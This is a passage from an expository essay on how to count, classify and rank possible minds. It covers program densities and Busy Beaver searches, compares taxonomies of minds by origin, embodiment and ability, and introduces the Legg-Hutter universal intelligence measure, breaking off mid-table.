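1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, 13, 15, 8, …

contains every positive whole number exactly once, with two odd numbers for each even one, and the limiting share of even numbers on it is one third. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove a more general result. Any set of whole numbers can be recoded as another set that carries the same information and has any density one likes. To bring an infinite set down to density zero, for instance, they multiply its second member by 2, its third by 3, and so on, which spreads the members out.

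Whole numbers have a normal order, 1, 2, 3, but minds don't, because their numbers come from a programming language that somebody has to design. A designer could change any language for lamp agents so that a text starting with 0 runs the rest of the text as a program in the old language, while a text starting with 1 means "always press L", whatever comes after. Every old program still works and is only one bit longer, but at least half of the texts of every length now mean "always press L". Another designer could make every text starting with 1 run a program that plays chess brilliantly, and then at least half of all texts would produce brilliant chess players.

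Real programming languages have quirks of this sort. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that far more C++ texts contain syntax errors than don't. We can say that a faulty text isn't a program, or that it is a program that does nothing. The choice usually doesn't matter, but it is crucial for a claim about "almost every program", because under the second convention almost every program does nothing.

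Another option is to replace equal weights with weights that favor short programs. Suppose the one-bit strings share half of the total weight, the two-bit strings a quarter, the three-bit strings an eighth, and so on. The weights then add up to 1, but the 2,046 strings of up to ten bits have 99.9% of the total. A slower decline would spread the weight over more strings, but the problem would remain. Whatever the weights, if they add up to 1, their running total passes 0.99 after finitely many minds. "Most minds" then means some finite collection at the front of the list, and the infinitely many others share less than 1% of the weight. The universal prior, which weights environments in a similar way, has the same feature.

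Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits leaves finitely many strings, so they can be weighted evenly. However, half of them are exactly a trillion bits long, and the ten greatest lengths account for 99.9% of them. What most of these strings do depends on how the language treats leftover text. If it ignores everything after an end marker, weighting the strings evenly favours short programs. For example, a program that takes 20 bits, including the marker, accounts for about one in a million of the trillion-bit strings.

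Claims about "all but finitely many" policies do not depend on how the policies are ordered. For example, a person can perfectly predict only finitely many policies, so these have density zero in any list that includes each computable policy exactly once. But a weighting by program length could still give them most of the weight.

### What a random program does

Questions about shares have definite answers once the machine and the way of counting are fixed. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, but Hamkins and Miasnikov describe a quick method that solves it for almost every program of one common kind of Turing machine. This machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape with a left end and no right end. A program is a table of instructions for n states, and the share of programs for which the method works approaches 100% as n grows.

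The method is to run the program for n steps and see whether it stops, or runs off the left end of the tape, before it returns to a state it has already used. The proof that this nearly always happens has three parts:

1. If a program has an enormous number of states, each step in its early run nearly always leads to a state that it hasn't used before.
2. Half of the possible instructions for a new state move left and half move right, so these early steps behave like a walk directed by coin tosses.
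3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk, starting at the left end, is certain to go over the edge eventually.

Almost every program therefore falls off the tape before doing anything interesting. The hard cases that make the halting problem unsolvable still exist, but their share of all programs shrinks towards zero.

The proof requires a tape with an edge, so it fails in the equally common model where the tape runs forever in both directions. In that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov can easily tell whether a program stops for only about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction to stop in their tables. They call this sensitivity to the model unsatisfactory and leave open how far the result extends. Even on the one-way tape, the share of programs that stop depends on the definition of stopping. It is 0% because they don't count falling off the edge as stopping, and it would be 100%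 if they did.

They also prove that almost every program on this machine gives answers for only finitely many inputs. A policy must give an action for every history, so almost no program on this machine computes a policy. If a mind must have a policy, the share of programs here that are minds is zero, even though there are infinitely many such programs.

Programs rarely run for a long time and then stop, and this result depends less on the choice of weights. According to *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012), it holds under any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. However, *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* notes that the share of programs that stop at all differs between types of universal machine.

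### Minsky's small machines

Some researchers have examined the shortest programs one by one instead of proving theorems about the long ones. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, describes how he and his student Daniel Bobrow listed Turing machines in order, starting with those that had the fewest rules, and ran the first few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, over and over.

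Minsky took this as a fragment of arithmetic and called these counters A-machines. He inferred that machines that count in a similar but different way, his B-machines, must be so much more complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first. His explanation, the sparseness principle, was that small sets of rules can have vast consequences but there are few such sets, so two simple processes that produce similar results will usually produce identical ones. Arithmetic seems to fit this principle, since nobody can make a useful number system without 4. Evolution also tends to try simple things first, so intelligent aliens would probably have come across the same arithmetic, and perhaps the same ideas of objects, causes and goals. People and aliens could therefore talk if both sides wanted to.

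Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". He thinks they may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, and that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can vary in many ways. His experiment shows which machines come first when we list them by their number of Turing's rules, but that order depends on the notation, and a different language could have a B-machine as a single instruction. The inference applies to aliens only if what is simple in Turing's notation is roughly what is simple for evolution to produce. This is plausible for counting but much less so for goals, and Minsky warns that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple.

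### Every machine with five states

A far larger search now covers every Turing machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape. Its purpose was to find the fifth Busy Beaver value, which is the largest number of steps that any of these machines can take and still stop. This required establishing whether each machine stops. The value is 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which an online collaboration finished in 2024 and checked with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step.

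There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables of instructions for five states, but the proof handles only 181,385,789 machines. The search starts by running a machine with an empty table. Whenever the machine reaches a blank instruction, the search branches on the possible ways to fill it in. Instructions a machine never reaches stay blank, so tables that differ only in those instructions count as one machine. The search also skips mirror images and machines that differ only in the names of their states.

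This convention about sameness greatly changes the shares. With 4 of the 21 possible first instructions, the machine stays in its starting state and moves along the blank tape for ever. Tables that begin this way make up 19% of the 16.7 trillion tables but account for only 2 of the 181,385,789 machines. The search also leaves out tables with no gaps, because a machine stops only at a gap.

| States | Possible tables | Machines in the search | Share that stop |
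|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 61 | 31% |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 | 33% |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 858,909 | 29% |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 181,385,789 | 27% |

Four rows are too few to suggest a limit as the number of states grows. Even the number of machines in the last row was unknown until the proof was finished, because nobody can tell which instructions a machine will reach without knowing whether it stops.

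The machines' behavior partly supports Minsky. A single check for loops identified about 127 million of the 133 million machines that never stop, in line with his report that most machines repeat themselves. But different kinds of counters turn up early. Blanchard and colleagues found five-state machines that count in base 2, base 3 and base 3/2, and others that write each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before). Machines that count in different ways are evidently simple enough to find without a very long search, though a defender of Minsky could say that they use different notations for the same arithmetic.

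No general method worked for 13 of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them settles into a loop only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. A random sample of a million machines would miss all 13 about 93% of the time, so sampling is a good way to learn about typical behavior but a poor way to find the full range of possible behavior.

*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* reports a similar search of all programs of up to 84 bits for a register machine, another simple model of a computer. Every program that stops does so within 100 instructions, and the paper proves that the rest never stop.

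### Six states and beyond

The six-state case is open. The search produces about 33 billion machines, and according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 of them remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. AI systems have helped with a substantial share of the recent solutions. The machine with the longest known run that ends was found in June 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the numbers involved are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

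One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and applies a rule repeatedly. If the number is even, it multiplies it by 3/2. If it is odd, it multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra stops only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability of this at less than 1 in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but nobody has proved that it won't happen. They predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value.

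About 4 in every 100 million six-state machines are undecided, so the share that stop is already known to several decimal places. But the claim that no six-state machine beats the current record and then stops depends on every undecided machine. The claim about shares is easier to settle here because the list of machines and the rule for counting them are fixed.

For larger machines, mathematicians can't determine even the exact share that stop. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, reports that a contributor called Legion built a 493-state machine that never stops, although the standard axioms of set theory can't prove this, even with a strong extra axiom. If mathematicians could prove from the standard axioms exactly how many 493-state machines stop, they could in principle run all of them until that many had stopped, which would prove that the rest, including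 Legion's, never stop. Since the standard axioms can't prove that about Legion's machine, they can't prove the number either.

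## How have artificial minds been sorted by origin, substrate and capability?

Sorting minds is easier than finding out what share of them have some property, because it doesn't require counting. It only requires a question with different answers for different minds, such as where a mind came from, what it is made of or what it can do. Yampolskiy collected several sorting schemes in 2014, and other writers have added more since.

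A good classification has a class for every case and doesn't put any case in two classes at once. It should also support inferences, so that knowing a mind's class tells us something beyond what we used to put it there. "Mammal" is a good class in this respect, since an animal that feeds its young on milk almost certainly has hair as well. Four cases are useful for testing the schemes:

- a language model that uses one set of weights (the numbers fixed by training) to hold many conversations at once
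- an uploaded human, meaning an accurate software simulation of a particular person
- an octopus
- an ant colony

### Where a mind came from

Yampolskiy sorts mind designs into four classes by origin. The first three are copies of existing minds, such as uploads; minds produced by natural or artificial evolution; and minds designed to have particular properties. The fourth class is "Boltzmann brains", complete minds that arise when particles happen to fall into the right arrangement. This would almost never happen in any one place, but it probably happens somewhere in a vast enough universe.

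The octopus and the ant colony evolved, and the upload is a copy. The language model is harder to place. Engineers chose its structure and training method, but a training algorithm found its weights through a long series of small adjustments, many of which made the model better at predicting text that people had written. This process is partly design and partly something like evolution, though without a population of competing models. It also involves some copying, because the text came from people.

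A mind can also have several origins in sequence. An upload is a copy of a mind that evolved, and if an engineer then removes its fear of heights, it is partly designed as well. Counting only the most recent step would put the edited upload in one class, but Yampolskiy doesn't give such a rule. He also suggests that a powerful mind could generate a weaker one as an idea. It is hard to say whether someone who imagines a character in enough detail to produce a mind has designed that mind or copied one.

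The main problem with sorting a catalogue of all possible minds by origin is that a program doesn't have an origin. In Yampolskiy's numbering, the upload of a particular person is a whole number, which a copying machine, a designer or a very long run of coin tosses could produce. Origin therefore sorts only minds that actually exist, and copies of a single program could be in all four classes. Yampolskiy leaves open whether we could infer a mind's origin from its design or actions. We could often be nearly certain, though never completely. For example, coin tosses are very unlikely to produce a program with detailed and accurate memories of a childhood in Leeds.

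Yampolskiy also sorts minds by the knowledge they start with, which may be none, broad general knowledge or expertise in a few fields. The language model's category depends on when we say it began, because it had no knowledge before training and a great deal by the time its developer released it.

### What a mind is made of and what it controls

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel listed kinds of minds in his 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern*. Yampolskiy gives eight of them:

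| Kind | Description |
|---|---|
| Singly embodied | Controls one physical or simulated system |
| Multiply embodied | Controls several separate systems |
| Flexibly embodied | Controls a changing number of systems |
| Non-embodied | Runs on physical hardware but doesn't use it as a body in the usual way |
| Body-centered | Consists of patterns that arise between a physical system and its surroundings |
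| Mindplex | A group of cooperating units, each of which is itself a mind |
| Quantum | Has a body that relies on quantum physics |
| Classical | Has a body that relies on classical physics |

An ant colony fits at least three of these categories. If we treat the ants as its body, it is multiply embodied, and also flexibly embodied because the number of ants changes as they hatch and die. It is a mindplex if each ant has a mind. A language model that only exchanges text is non-embodied, but it becomes flexibly embodied if it can operate a varying number of other machines.

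Much of this overlap comes from putting everything in one list. According to the forum post *Ben Goertzel’s “Kinds of Minds”*, the book classifies minds in several separate ways. It first distinguishes minds with enormous computing resources, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, from minds with modest ones. It then classifies the second group by whether they have bodies and how many, whether they depend on tools, whether they are mindplexes or fully unified, and whether they depend on a society. An ant colony can be both flexibly embodied and a mindplex, since embodiment and unity are classified separately.

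O’Rourke (2026), in *Taxonomic Identification of Cognitive Architectures*, also keeps the questions apart, using Latin names in the style of biology. The question about material has two answers. *Machinaria* contain no living tissue, while *Organomachina* combine living tissue with computing parts in a feedback loop. The question about organisation has three:

- *Cognitiva* keep an internal state over long periods, settle conflicts between their own goals or possible actions, and adapt when they meet a constraint.
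- *Collectiva* coordinate many parts without unified control.
- *Instrumenta* are tools with none of the three abilities that *Cognitiva* have.

Systems with only some of the three abilities go into *Collectiva* or *Instrumenta*, but some of them fit neither. For example, a single machine that remembers its past but can't settle conflicts between its goals is not a collective, and its memory should keep it out of *Instrumenta*.

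The scheme is more helpful for language models. O'Rourke points out that developers can build one model into systems with very different abilities. A model that forgets each conversation when it ends would count as a tool, but the same weights with a permanent memory and a way of choosing between goals might belong to *Cognitiva*. The scheme therefore classifies the whole system rather than the weights. O'Rourke also distinguishes source architectures from the instances derived from them, which none of the older schemes does. However, the scheme covers only synthetic and hybrid systems, so it has no class for an octopus or an ant colony. It also leaves out uploads, because it is limited to kinds of system that already exist.

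### Grades of ability

J. Storrs Hall, another AI researcher, graded minds against humans in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Yampolskiy lists six grades:

| Grade | Ability |
|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Below the human level |
| Diahuman | At the human level in some areas, but not generally intelligent |
| Parahuman | Similar to a human but not identical, such as an augmented person |
| Allohuman | As capable as a human, but in different areas |
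| Epihuman | Slightly above the human level |
| Hyperhuman | Far above the human level |

Hall meant these as stages that a developing AI may reach, and they seem to run in order from lowest to highest. But a mind usually has different levels in different areas, so we can't give it a single place in that order without a rule for combining its levels. Suppose a machine is 100 times as good as a person at arithmetic and a hundredth as good at picking things up, and that only these two abilities matter.

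- The ordinary average of 100 and 0.01 is about 50, so the machine is hyperhuman.
- The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is exactly 1. The machine is as capable as a human but in different areas, so it is allohuman.
- If a mind is only as good as its weakest ability, the machine scores 0.01 and is hypohuman.

It is arguably diahuman too, since it reaches the human level in one area without being generally intelligent. We can't tell from Hall's names which rule to use.

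Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a general version of this objection. They consider dividing thinking into types of task, weighting the types and combining the results into one score. A system might score 3.56 on "Model X", but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. They therefore reject the familiar ranking from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence. Even if the ranking were real, they add, a machine could pass the human level without ever having a human mix of abilities, just as two hikers can pass the same height on different paths.

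Animals raise the same problem. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank animals such as parrots, squirrels, octopuses and blue whales from least to most intelligent. There is no scientific evidence for such an order. On Hall's ladder, the octopus is hypohuman if we test it on human tasks but might be allohuman if we include tasks that suit octopuses.

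Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest sorting minds by familiarity instead. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it also works as we do. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far. They acknowledge that familiarity depends on the reference group one chooses. Hall's grades also compare minds with humans, but their names make them sound like amounts of ability.

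### Problems instead of people

To avoid using humans as the standard, Yampolskiy suggests sorting minds with classes from complexity theory, which groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them. One example is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list without travelling more than a given distance. He proposes one class for minds that can efficiently solve problems in P and another for minds that can efficiently solve NP-complete problems. Minds with general intelligence, such as humans, would form a class he calls "AI-complete".

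These classes are defined exactly for problems but are hard to apply to minds. Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger without limit, but an octopus, for example, only meets problems up to a certain size. A lookup table can immediately answer every problem of limited size. If we allow minds unlimited paper and time, anyone who can follow written instructions can solve every problem in P efficiently. An upload, the mind it was copied from and a clerk following instructions are then all in the same class, and there may be no minds in the class above.

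The AI-complete class again uses humans as the standard. It also breaks the ordering of the classes, because it includes humans even though they have no known way to solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

### One axis for every ability

Havel (2013), in *On the Way to Intelligence Singularity*, imagines an "intelligence space" with a separate axis for every conceivable ability, whether it belongs to humans, machines, both or nothing yet known. Some axes have a numerical scale, some allow only "better" and "worse", and some only "yes" and "no". Each mind is a single point, and a mind further along an axis always has more of that ability.

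Two axes are enough to show what kind of ranking this gives. The scores below are invented, and the upload has a robot body.

| Mind | Translating | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9 | 0 |
| Octopus | 0 | 7 |
| Uploaded human | 6 | 8 |

The upload is better than the octopus at both tasks, so it ranks above the octopus. The language model is better than the other two at translating and worse at handling objects, so it ranks neither above nor below them. Havel's axes therefore give only a partial order, as does the cautious rule for comparing policies in the lamp example.

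Choosing weights makes the order total. Let w be the weight on translating and 1 − w the weight on handling objects. The language model then scores 9w, the octopus 7 − 7w and the upload 8 − 2w. The language model comes last if w is below 0.44, second if w is between 0.44 and 0.73, and first if w is above 0.73. No weights put the octopus above the upload. With any number of axes, if one mind is at least as good as another on every axis, no weighting ranks it lower. If each is better on at least one axis, their order depends on the weights.

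Adding scores also assumes that the numbers mean something beyond their order. With equal weights, the language model scores higher than the octopus, 4.5 to 3.5. If we square all the scores for handling objects, the three minds keep their order on that axis, but the octopus now scores higher, 24.5 to 4.5. If an axis allows only "better" and "worse", we have no basis for choosing one set of numbers over the other.

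The partial order ranks fewer pairs of minds as we add axes. If abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two minds beats the other at everything would be 1 in 2 for two abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Real abilities are often positively correlated, which raises these chances. But Havel's space has an axis for every conceivable ability, so it probably leaves nearly all pairs of very different minds unranked.

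Havel is even more cautious, comparing two minds only if their profiles, the directions from the origin to their points, are roughly the same. In the example, the upload's profile differs from the octopus's by about 37 degrees, so he might refuse to compare them even though the upload is better at both tasks. Profiles don't sort minds into classes either, because small differences in direction can add up, as small differences between algorithms do. They are better for describing change. A mind that improves without changing its profile moves outwards, one that retrains changes direction, and one that discovers a new skill moves along an axis where it used to be at zero.

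Havel also distinguishes an individual's intelligence from the "generic" intelligence of a group, which combines the best abilities of its members. Humans in general can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, though very few individuals can. He would treat a group together with its network of interactions as an individual of a higher order. An ant colony, each ant, and "the ant" in general therefore have separate points. For the language model, we could plot one point for each conversation or a single point for the weights.

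Havel says the space is a metaphor and not a mathematical model. He doesn't expect anyone to measure imagination or intuition, or to list every ability. The space covers every mind only because no one has to specify its axes.

### Lists that mix several questions

*A Taxonomy of Minds*, which Kelly posted on The Technium in 2007, has 29 entries. Some describe a mind's speed ("super fast human mind"), and others describe its material, knowledge, emotion or usefulness to people. Kelly says the entries are in no order, may contradict one another, and include both examples and classes. He was collecting ideas rather than presenting a finished classification, and he asked readers for more.

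The list includes minds with both general intelligence and self-awareness, minds with only general intelligence and minds with only self-awareness. Adding minds with neither would give four classes that cover every case without overlapping, provided somebody could test for the two properties.

Kelly also classifies minds by their ability to create greater minds. An M2 mind can create a greater mind, an M3 mind can create a greater mind that can itself create a greater one, and so on without end. Every M3 mind is also an M2 mind, so these classes are nested. The classes also depend on knowing which minds are greater, which is not always clear on Havel's axes, for example when a mind builds another that translates better but has clumsier hands.

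The Technium's list is based on the idea that no mind can do everything perfectly, so powerful minds have to make trade-offs, and different kinds of minds make them in different ways. Great strength in one area could then be a sign of weakness in another, but inferring the weakness would require knowing which strengths exclude which, and the list doesn't specify this.

Patrick Roberts's "Taxonomy of Minds", from his 2009 book *Mind Making*, has ten headings, most with questions, such as whether a mind can doubt its beliefs, sense its own physical condition, recognise its kin or share beliefs with other minds. Several questions are about how well a mind does something, and "Feel" has only the remark that we imagine an equally intelligent machine would lack our conscious experience. If all ten headings were yes-or-no questions, they would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes that cover every mind and never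 overlap. Sloman's 1984 paper contains fifteen similar divisions. Yampolskiy leaves it to readers to judge whether Roberts's scheme is useful.

Sorting minds by separate questions removes the overlap between classes, but some answers remain uncertain. Roberts, for example, asks whether a mind's behaviour changes with experience. A language model's replies depend on what the user said earlier in the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so whether it learns depends on whether we count the weights or the conversation as the mind.

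### Circles inside circles

Yudkowsky maps minds as nested regions, with humans as a tiny dot in the middle. Around them are transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but would still be people in some sense, and then posthuman minds, which include everything a transhuman might grow into. Beyond these are all other minds, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The space of minds lies within a larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection, since it produces complex designs without being a mind.

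The map's regions are deliberately nested, so each mind's class is the smallest region that contains it. An upload is a human or a transhuman. An octopus is in the outermost region of minds because it is not a person and nobody expects a person to grow into an octopus. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier version of the map in which the circle around humans is biological life, which places the octopus much closer to us. An ant colony may be a mind or only an optimization process, and the map includes no test to decide which it is.

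The size of the posthuman region also depends on which changes count as growing up. Yampolskiy asks whether one mind could gradually turn into another without being destroyed. If a transhuman could edit itself step by step into any other program, it might grow into any mind, so all minds would be posthuman and the outermost region would be empty.

AIXI is also a difficult case, at the outer boundary of what counts as a mind. Yudkowsky suggests that it is arguably a powerful optimization process that we wouldn't recognise as a mind, since it could not recognise itself in a mirror despite having infinite computing power. Goertzel's scheme, however, classes AIXI as a mind with enormous resources.

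Rosenbloom (2023) also proposes a nested hierarchy of three levels of intelligence, based on a series of definitions. A wider space around the hierarchy includes approximations to those definitions. Natural and artificial intelligence are regions of this space, and humanlike intelligence is where they overlap.

### Maps with empty regions

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) plot real systems in three spaces, each with three axes, and look for gaps between those systems. Each space is modelled on the morphospace from biology, whose axes are traits and which includes both real and possible forms.

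| Space | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, robots made of living cells |
| With neurons or artificial counterparts | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Insect colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Pairs of a human and an AI | Complexity of the AI, human control over the exchange, depth of the exchange | ELIZA, robot pets, language models |

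One axis of the last space is uncertain, because the caption of its diagram gives the complexity of the human in place of human control. The choice affects where cases are placed. A clever person who has lost control of an obsessive exchange with a chatbot would be high in complexity but low in control, and Solé and colleagues treat this kind of case as a new danger.

Solé and colleagues chose the axes by judgement. They argue that biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, and that it is more productive to compare many cases along a few relevant dimensions. They also positioned the systems by judgement, relative to one another, and say that the space is "not metric", so distances in it have no exact meaning. They cite as a model David Raup's 1966 study of shells, in which the axes were numbers in a formula for a coiled shell, such as how fast the coil widens. Anyone could measure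 a shell and plot it on those axes, but nobody can yet measure the "computational complexity" of an ant colony in this way.

Agency comes closest to having a formula. Solé and colleagues define a quantity J as a system's expected distance from breakdown, added up over some period. A system's agency is then |∂J/∂π|, or how much J changes when the system's policy π changes slightly, so a system has more agency if its actions affect its survival more.

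Suppose the agent with two buttons is a robot powered by the lamp's light, and J increases by one for every cycle the lamp is lit. The robot presses R with probability p. In *Right*, where pressing R lights the lamp, J over ten cycles is 10p, so the robot's agency is 10. If the lamp is always lit, J is 10 whatever the robot does, so its agency is 0. By this definition, an octopus also loses agency when it moves from the sea to a well-run aquarium. Because the same program can have high agency in one environment and none in another, we can't determine its agency by examining the program alone. This fits the argument of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a frame of reference.

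Solé and colleagues draw different conclusions from the empty regions in each space:

- In the space without neurons, they don't think the gaps show that anything is impossible. Evolution has tried only a narrow range of designs, and laboratories prefer familiar materials, so the gaps may be places where engineers could build something new.
- In the space with neurons, artificial systems have high computational complexity and low agency, and there is a wide gap between them and living things. Solé and colleagues explain it by the fact that people can copy, pause and restart machines, and give them goals from outside, whereas an organism has to keep itself alive.
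- In the space of pairs, the region of complex AI and rich conversation was almost empty until language models filled it.

The last of these is a good reason for caution about the others, since it shows that a gap may only mean that nobody has built such a system yet. Solé and colleagues attribute gaps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of design. An empty region looks the same whether it results from a permanent physical constraint or from a limit of design that may soon be overcome. Some of the axes also affect one another, as Solé and colleagues acknowledge, so certain corners may be empty because one kind of complexity requires another.

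The agency gap depends heavily on the definition of agency. If agency means keeping oneself in existence, machines that don't have to do so will have little of it, however they behave. Even under this definition, it is not obvious how much agency a language model has. If its developer withdraws models that users dislike, its continued existence depends partly on its replies.

Hybrid systems are another difficulty. A slime mould spreading over a dish is a natural system, but one finding a short path through a maze counts as a hybrid, because people built the maze and its walls help produce the solution. By this standard, an octopus opening a jar in a laboratory might also be a hybrid. Solé and colleagues accept that the boundary of such systems is unclear.

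### The four cases in every scheme

| Scheme | Language model | Uploaded human | Octopus | Ant colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, origin | Partly designed, evolved and copied | Copied from an evolved mind | Evolved | Evolved |
| Goertzel | Non-embodied or flexibly embodied | Singly embodied if it has a simulated or robot body | Singly embodied | Multiply or flexibly embodied, perhaps a mindplex |
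| O’Rourke | *Machinaria*; a tool or *Cognitiva*, depending on the rest of the system | No class until one exists | No class | No class |
| Hall | Depends on how we combine abilities | Parahuman, or higher if it runs fast | Hypohuman or allohuman | Hypohuman or allohuman |
| Yampolskiy, complexity | Depends on whether it counts as generally intelligent | AI-complete | Unclear | Unclear |
| Havel | One point, or one per conversation | One point | One point | One for the colony and one for each ant |
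| Kelly | Several entries, such as access to all known facts | "Super fast human mind" if it runs fast | No obvious entry | "Global mind" or "hive mind" |
| Roberts, learning | Yes within a conversation, no for the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if we count changes in the colony |
| Yudkowsky | Outermost region of minds | Human or transhuman | Outermost region, or biological life on the earlier map | The same as the octopus, or not a mind |
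| Solé and colleagues | One half of a human–AI pair | No place given | Space with neurons | Space with neurons; simple individuals, much interaction |

The octopus is the easiest to classify, since it has one body, one history and no copies. The language model and the ant colony are harder because it is unclear how many minds each counts as. Before sorting them, someone has to decide whether to classify the colony or the ants, and the weights or the conversations. The upload is easy to classify while only one copy is running, but a thousand running copies raise the same question as the language model.

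### What a class tells us about its members

Yes-or-no questions can always divide minds into classes that cover every case and never overlap, so those two conditions are easy to meet. Dividing minds by whether their number in an enumeration is even or odd meets both conditions but is useless. It is harder to find classes that support inferences about their members.

Yudkowsky argues that we can generalize about humans but not about AIs. All humans share a brain architecture, so what we learn about some people is usually a good guide to others, whereas two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia. He compares having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. His argument is right about possible AIs but less convincing about the ones people have built, because developers copy one another's methods, and two language models with similar designs and training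 text probably have a lot in common.

Grouping minds by ability is a risky basis for inference when the minds in a group work differently. In humans, high IQ scores may go together with other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we can't conclude that language models have those abilities just because they can beat the average person on IQ tests. Similarly, an image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but this doesn't show that it is bad at recognising images in general, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack general intelligence.

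Origin tells us more about a mind, although it is not a property of programs. If a mind is an accurate copy of someone, we can infer almost everything about it from the original. If it evolved, we can infer less, but still something. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, even an octopus has to find its way around, eat and mate, as we do, while AI systems share none of these needs with us. Knowing that a mind was designed tells us very little until we know who designed it and what they wanted.

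These inferences depend on how minds actually come about. Natural selection makes animals that look for food common and animals with no interest in it rare. No such process shapes Yampolskiy's list of all possible minds. For every program that behaves like a hungry octopus, the list has others that differ only in never wanting to eat, and nothing about the list makes them rarer.

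## Can one number rank all agents by intelligence?

Havel's axes can rank very different minds only after someone decides how much each ability counts. Legg and Hutter use the same weights for every agent. Their measure, **Legg-Hutter intelligence**, is a weighted average of an agent's success over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the theory behind this measure, treating machine intelligence as a continuum with the theory's ideal agent at the far end.

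### From a sentence to a formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter reduce a range of psychologists' definitions to the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then formalize each part of it.

Goals are expressed as rewards, which can guide a dog or a machine, even though dogs and most machines can't understand a task explained in words. The environment determines what earns a reward, so choosing an environment also means choosing a goal.

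The range of environments has to be wide because an agent with a fixed habit can do well in a narrow range. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one is right only 18% of the time, and a player who notices the bias will switch to two.

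Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, to make the range as wide as they reasonably can. These environments can still behave randomly, because only the probabilities have to be computable. For example, a program can output equal probabilities for heads and tails even though it can't predict how a fair coin will land.

A plain average over all these environments is impossible, for the same reason that the minds on an infinite list can't have equal weights. Some environments must count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering the agent's position. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments fit what it has seen so far. The usual advice is Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests reward people for following it. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says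 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58.

A sensible choice can still turn out badly. Suppose a man points to $10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note whenever you say yes. After twelve rounds, you should say yes again, even if, unknown to you, he shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards good use of Occam's razor on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

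Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The weight halves with every extra bit because, if someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular K-bit program is 2⁻ᴷ. No program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can produce at most one program, and the weights add up to no more than 1. Without that condition, the eight three-bit strings would have a total weight of 1, the sixteen four-bit strings would add another 1, and the sum would grow without limit.

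The result is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the value of the policy in that environment, which here is simply the total reward it can expect.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, which is always between 0 and 1.

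A weighting that gives every computable environment some weight is a **universal prior**, and 2⁻ᴷ is the standard one.

### Two agents in three environments

Suppose three environments, X, Y and Z, have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A performs very well in X and poorly in Y and Z, while agent B is mediocre in X and performs very well in Y and Z.

| Environment | Weight | Value for A | Value for B | A's contribution | B's contribution |
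|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
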